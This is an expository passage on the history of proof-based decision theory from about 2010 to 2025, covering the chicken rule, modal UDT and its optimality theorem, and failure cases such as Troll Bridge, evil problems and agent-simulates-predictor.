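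In Newcomb's problem the argument needs two lemmas. First, S proves the correct utilities for action 1 (box B alone) and action 2 (both boxes), which follow from the code of world() as before. Second, S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S also proved that action 1 gives 42. Action 1 can't give two different utilities, so S would prove that the agent doesn't return 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S is sound, so the agent compares the two correct utilities and takes box B alone.

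Slepnev first wrote that the agent's move would make S inconsistent. A reader called Misha corrected this to "unsound". The difference matters because S can be consistent but unsound. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is unsound, but it is consistent if PA is. An argument about the order of the checks, which commenters worked out for the Prisoner's Dilemma, also applies to Newcomb's problem.

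Suppose the agent checks action 1 first. Since S proves that PA proves everything, it also proves that S proves everything, including "the agent does not return 1". S therefore proves that the chicken rule makes the agent return 1, and hence that the agent does not return 2. But S has no actual proof that the agent doesn't return 1, because such a proof would make S inconsistent. The agent moves on to action 2, finds the proof that it won't take that action, and so takes both boxes under the chicken rule. It gets $1,000 because S, though consistent, contains a false statement.

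Commenters discussed at length whether the argument defeats itself. If a sound system proves that the agent returns 1, it presumably also proves that the agent doesn't return 2, and then the chicken rule makes the agent return 2. The argument doesn't defeat itself, because S can't prove the second lemma, which relies on the soundness of S. A stronger system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, can prove the result about an agent that uses PA. An agent could use set theory too, but then the people analysing it would have to assume that set theory is sound.

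Slepnev valued the model for its notion of optimality. The agent returns whichever action its formal system proves to be optimal, if there is one, and the oracle prevents the system from proving that only one action is possible. The proof also works for a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs. A commenter suggested that the agent could assign a utility of 0 to actions whose utility it couldn't prove, instead of giving up. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the result optimal, because such cases often come from asymmetric games, for which he had no good solution.

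Nesov wrote in a comment that he had worked out the rule explicitly in April 2011, as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In December, a few days before the post, Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.

Benson-Tilsen found the rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution", although he proved that, for a simple class of agents that know their search order, no essentially different method guarantees the best action. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and might not keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also doesn't extend easily to probabilities. The obvious analogue is to immediately take any action with probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this might only give such actions infinitesimal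 probabilities.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a case that the rule supposedly misses. Brain scans show that an agent will imagine the number 5 before it chooses. If it were to choose the $10, it would have imagined 10 first, so it would have imagined both numbers. Any payoff for the $10 follows from this contradiction, and the agent never had to prove what it would choose. The objection doesn't seem to work against the version with an oracle. If S proves that choosing the $10 leads to a contradiction, S also proves that the agent won't choose it. In step 1, the agent checks whether S proves that statement by any route, so the rule applies.

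### Nesov's version without an oracle

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, showed how to get the same guarantee for Newcomb's problem with a finite computation instead of a halting oracle, which no computer has. The "diagonal" trick in the title comes from the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. For any supposed universal predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. An agent can use the same trick to stop its own inference system from predicting its decision.

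Without an oracle, the agent can't make its decision unprovable forever, because it halts. It only has to avoid finding the proof before it decides. As a warning, Nesov gives a contrived inference system that begins by listing two true statements, that action 1 implies a payoff of 0 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 1,000. An agent using this system takes both boxes, which makes the first statement true.

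Let L be a length that covers the genuine proofs about both actions, and let N be the number of steps the agent takes to go through all proofs up to that length. The agent goes through proofs in order of length, so it will have the genuine figures and decide within N steps. Before deciding, it runs its inference system for a certain number of steps, and if a prediction of its action turns up, it does something else. If this check covers the first N steps, a sound system can't predict the decision before the agent makes it.

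Ruling out spurious figures requires a longer check. Suppose there were a proof within N steps that action 1 gives 0. Combined with the genuine proof that action 1 gives 1,000,000, it would refute action 1 in only a few steps more than 2L. Nesov therefore has the agent check a larger number of steps, M, enough to cover every proof of that length. The agent would then find the refutation and take action 1 anyway, making the refutation false. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so the spurious proof doesn't exist within the first N steps. The agent finds the correct figures and takes box B alone.

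This method requires the programmer to know L. A commenter called endoself objected that the number of protected steps is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could lengthen the proofs about the agent and therefore increase L. For some designs, no number might be large enough. Nesov accepted that this could happen. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's code doesn't appear in the genuine proofs. In other problems, the method needs a value of L that is still an upper bound after the programmer has used it to set the length of the check.

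## Provability logic, an optimality theorem and the remaining failures, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, Benson-Tilsen used a simple model to prove that nothing essentially different from the chicken rule is sure to work. The agent in the model has a provability oracle and, for each action, a list of possible utilities in a fixed order. For each action, it records the first utility u on the list for which PA proves "if I take this action, the utility is u", then it takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The actual utility depends only on the action, and PA can prove the true utility of each action.

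The utility the agent records for an action is always either the true one or the first one on the list. PA proves a false utility as well as the true one only if it refutes the action, and the agent then records whichever utility it checks first.

An agent takes the $5 if it checks a payoff of 5 first for the $5 and a payoff of 0 first for the $10, because this search order lets the five-and-ten derivation succeed.

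The agent avoids this by checking the highest possible utility first for every action. A refuted action would then get the highest possible utility. If the agent took that action and got less, PA would have proved something false, which a sound system never does. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best choice when the designer knows only the actions and the possible utilities. If the agent starts too low for some action, it may never take that action, whatever its actual utility.

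This amounts to the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action makes that action look as attractive as possible. Slepnev's 2010 rule of taking the largest U gave the same protection, since the largest utility proved for an action is the one that a search from the top finds first. The theorem covers only agents that have an oracle and know their own search order, so it leaves open whether other agents need the rule.

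### Modal UDT

Slepnev rewrote the agent in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), and Fallenstein explained the translation from programs to formulas in *From halting oracles to modal logic*. Provability logic adds the symbol □ to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if", where □X means that PA proves X. The rewritten agent, known as modal UDT, works as follows.

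1. Start with the best outcome. For each action in turn, ask whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it does, take the action at once.
2. If no action passes, repeat the search for the next-best outcome, and so on down to the worst.
3. If nothing passes at all, take a default action.

In Fallenstein's example, world() returns 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Let A be the statement "agent() returns action 1" and U the statement "world() returns 10". The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that A implies U. Otherwise it takes action 2, which is also its default. Writing ↔ for "exactly when", the two programs become

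U ↔ A

A ↔ □(A → U).

Replacing U with A in the second line gives A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves "if A then A", so the right-hand side is true, and therefore A is true. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

A solution to an equation like this is called a fixed point. When A appears on the right only inside boxes, provability logic guarantees a solution that doesn't mention A, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The agent's choice is therefore well defined. Fallenstein also noted that an ordinary program can find the solution and check whether it is true, and so work out what the agent with an oracle would do.

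Now let action 2 be the one that pays 10. Then U is equivalent to "not A", and the agent's equation reduces to A ↔ □(not A). By Gödel's second theorem, the solution is □⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so the agent takes action 1 exactly when PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent takes action 2 and gets 10, but PA can't prove that it will.

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, because searching from the best outcome down has the same effect. Some spurious counterfactuals remain. In the original example, PA proves that the agent takes action 1, so it also proves that action 2 would bring 10. This is harmless because the agent gets 10 anyway. A commenter on Slepnev's post worked out the exact guarantee, which is that the agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals.

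### The optimality theorem and "evil" problems

A "fair" problem in Slepnev's sense, where only the action taken matters, is also called extensional. A problem is provably extensional if provability logic proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein proved that for each such problem there is a finite set of true axioms with which modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get, if it searches for proofs in PA plus those axioms. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* later strengthened this theorem.

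The axioms specify, for each action, what a program that always takes that action would receive. Let b be the best of these outcomes and k the first action that gives it.

1. Suppose the agent takes k. By extensionality it gets whatever the program that always takes k gets, and by the axioms this is b. The system therefore proves "if I take k, I get b", and the agent's search stops there at the latest.
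2. Suppose the search stops earlier, at some other pair of action and outcome. The agent takes that action, and since PA and the axioms are true, it really gets that outcome.
3. The search runs from best to worst, so this outcome is at least as good as b. No agent can do better than b, so the agent gets b.

The axioms more or less give the agent a table of payoffs, which makes the theorem seem weaker than it sounds. The later post improves on this by comparing modal UDT with any rival decision theory that provability logic can express. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what it gets. The agent can then prove that taking the rival's action would lead to the same outcome, so it either takes that action or finds one at least as good.

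A comment on the post also simplified the axioms. They don't have to describe the particular problem, because a strong enough consistency assumption settles every sentence of the relevant kind. The weakest assumption in the series is that PA is consistent, the next is that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and so on.

The theorem does not provide one agent that is best on every problem. A LessWrong user called drnickbone had shown that every decision theory has an "evil" problem on which it does badly. The problem computes what the target theory would do when facing this same problem, then gives the second-best outcome to an agent that does the same and the best outcome to an agent that does anything else. Even a program that takes a different action without any reasoning therefore does better than the target theory. The problem is extensional because the outcome depends only on the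 agent's action.

This is compatible with Fallenstein's theorem because the theorem lets the designer pick the axioms after seeing the problem. Modal UDT with stronger axioms can win on the evil problem for modal UDT with plain PA, but the stronger agent has an evil problem of its own. Fallenstein later argued that these failures may not matter much, because they show only that a different agent would have done better. If the target itself had acted differently, the problem would have computed that action instead and still given the target the second-best outcome.

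The theorem also fails for worlds that depend on proofs about the agent instead of running it. Patrick LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff described two such worlds. One gives a good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action a, and the other exactly when PA proves that it takes the alternative, b. A constant program can succeed in either world, but no modal agent succeeds in both. A modal agent's choice depends only on which statements are provable. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable and the agent would act the same way in both worlds. PA can prove this, so if it also proved that the agent takes a in one world and b in the other, it would prove its own consistency.

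### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which a proof-searching agent becomes certain of an implausible counterfactual. The original version is in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, and Abram Demski retold it as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the logical version, crossing yields −10 if PA is inconsistent and +10 if it is consistent, and not crossing yields 0. In a slightly simplified form, the agent crosses exactly when PA proves that crossing yields +10.

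Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument takes place inside PA.

1. Assume that S is provable, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. Given its code, the agent must have found a proof that crossing pays +10.
3. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent crosses because of it, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA also proves two different payoffs for crossing, −10 and +10, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
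5. The troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10, so S is true.

PA has proved that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent is certain that crossing would make the bridge explode, so it does not cross.

The chicken rule doesn't help, because PA doesn't prove that the agent won't cross. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that crossing pays +10, and the agent would cross. PA does prove that if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes. If the agent also had the axiom that PA is consistent, it would cross this bridge, in line with Fallenstein's theorem, but a troll that checked the consistency of the enlarged system would stop it again.

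The agent's reasoning is less obviously wrong than it looks. In one commenter's informal paraphrase, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that an agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent, but he objected to the agent's certainty. He argued that a chess player considering a move shouldn't expect the rest of the game to go badly on the grounds that only a lunatic would play it. That reasoning can be circular, because the player might avoid the move only because it looks insane, and it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

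Eisenstat's diagnosis was that the argument runs causally backwards. In it, the agent's crossing implies that the proof search succeeded, which implies that PA is inconsistent, even though the search causes the crossing. An observer who sees the agent cross can fairly infer this, but the same reasoning is a poor way to work out what would happen if the agent crossed. Causal decision theory avoids this kind of inference by cutting the links between an action and its causes, and Eisenstat thought that logic still lacked a good equivalent.

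His example also refutes Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could identify the right counterfactuals. Garrabrant's idea was that if "A implies B" has a short proof and "A implies not B" has only a much longer one, then B is what would happen if A were true. When the agent's search has a length limit n, the length of the proof that crossing ends badly grows only logarithmically in n. Any proof that crossing ends well must be longer than n, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one.

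Fallenstein had described a similar failure in 2015. One action always gives the second-best of three outcomes. The other, risky action gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it gives the worst. A program that always takes the risky action gets the best outcome. Modal UDT proves, again by Löb's theorem, that the risky action leads to the worst outcome, so it chooses the second-best outcome. Within PA, the agent can only take the risky action through the implicit chicken rule, which applies when PA has proved that the agent won't take that action.

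The failure is harder to excuse in Demski's probabilistic version. This agent maximises expected utility and is certain of whatever it can prove. Under a form of the chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields a utility of −10. The agent then expects to lose by crossing, so it could cross only through the chicken rule, and crossing would yield −10. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10, so the agent is certain of that outcome and refuses to cross. It would refuse even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10.

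One commenter objected that a realistic agent can prove only finitely many things, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski thought the argument still works if the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop.

### Agent simulates predictor

More computing power can also hurt a proof-searching agent. The "agent simulates predictor" problem is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent but can still reason about the agent. Gary Drescher proposed it in April 2010, distilling it from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev published it with a formal version in *example decision theory problem agent simulates* (2011).

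LaVictoire gave a precise version in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015). The predictor searches for proofs about the agent, up to a fixed length, in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It fills box B only if it finds a proof that the agent takes B alone. The agent uses modal UDT and searches for proofs in PA with no length limit. It has more computing power than the predictor but weaker axioms.

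The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove how it ends. If box B is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If box B is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and does not prove that any choice pays more. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of all this because it can prove that PA is sound. The predictor therefore foresees that the agent will take both boxes and leaves B empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

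The result changes if the agent uses ZFC with a length limit and the predictor uses PA with no limit. The agent can no longer trace the predictor's search, but it can prove that PA is sound and that PA can trace the agent's own limited search. It therefore knows that the prediction will match whatever it does. It proves that taking B alone pays $1,000,000, so it takes B alone. In *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, LaVictoire obtained the same pair of results with oracles of different strengths in place of length limits, following an idea of Jessica Taylor's.

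A commenter on LaVictoire's first version thought that taking both boxes might be correct, since the agent's system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, but still found it worrying that PA proves that taking B alone would pay nothing and doesn't prove that it would pay $1,000,000. In the discussion of the 2011 problem, somebody had asked whether the agent could prove that long proofs would cost it money and then disregard them. Agents using the decision theories of the time could prove this, but they would still act on the long proof.

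Running time matters in the related limited predictor problem, where the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished. An agent with an oracle finishes quickly and takes only box B. An agent that searches through proofs may fail if N has no short description. Any useful proof has to quote the world program, which contains all the digits of N, and searching all proofs of that length takes more than N steps. If N is large but has a short definition, a program that keeps track of its own running time can succeed.

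### Other programs and uncertain agents

Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* called the proof-based method "extremely powerful". The method doesn't require locating the agent within the world, because the proofs identify every place where the agent's output matters. Soares and Fallenstein accepted its reliance on an oracle, since they wanted a definition of the best choice and not a practical algorithm. Their main objection was that the method fails when used to judge another program.

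Suppose a world yields 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and someone uses the method to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the world yields 3. If the method checks Med before High, it names Med as the best action. The chicken rule can't help because the program doesn't act on the proofs. Slepnev had warned in 2010 that his "could" worked only for an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein found the failure troubling, and doubted that logically deriving an action's consequences was the right way to define the counterfactual.

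The same difficulty affects agents that use probabilities, since untaken actions can have probability zero. Giving those actions a small positive probability causes other problems. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein imagined an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, the agent's hardware is damaged and it would pay to be reset, so the action looks worse than it is.

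Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) reproduced the five-and-ten problem for agents that use logical induction, a method that sets the probabilities of mathematical statements through a betting market. A wealthy trader bets that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and the bet is cancelled if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent believes the market price and takes the $5, so the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round. If the agent occasionally picks an action at random, the trader does lose money, and the agent learns to take the $10. But a predictor can't foresee a random choice. In a Newcomb-like version that pays a large reward if the predictor predicts that the agent will take the $5, the agent learns from its random choices that the prediction doesn't depend on its action, and it misses the reward.

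Someone pointed out in reply to Garrabrant that logical inductors could handle this example if they gave probability one to everything already proved. But logical induction was meant for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions would lead to, and modal UDT doesn't help with those.

Discussion since then has partly revisited the earlier repairs. When spurious counterfactuals came up again on LessWrong in February 2023, one participant thought giving the programs an oracle was a bit like cheating. The reply was that modal UDT's result also holds without an oracle, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

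Another proposal has the agent reason about a modified copy of itself that returns a given action in the situation at hand. The proofs are then about something close to a constant program, so Löb's theorem causes no problem. One respondent agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem but compared it to causal decision theory and doubted that it would work in the harder cases UDT was meant for. The proposer conceded that such an agent would defect against a program that cooperates only if doing so makes the other player cooperate. Benson-Tilsen had considered something similar in 2014, with proofs about what other programs would get, but he kept the agent's own output in the proofs because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise their copies.

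In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) moved away from proof-based agents altogether. They asked when an agent would keep its own properties over time. Löb's theorem had seriously obstructed earlier work on this question with agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. Stuart Armstrong had observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and the paper sketches positive results for several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility.
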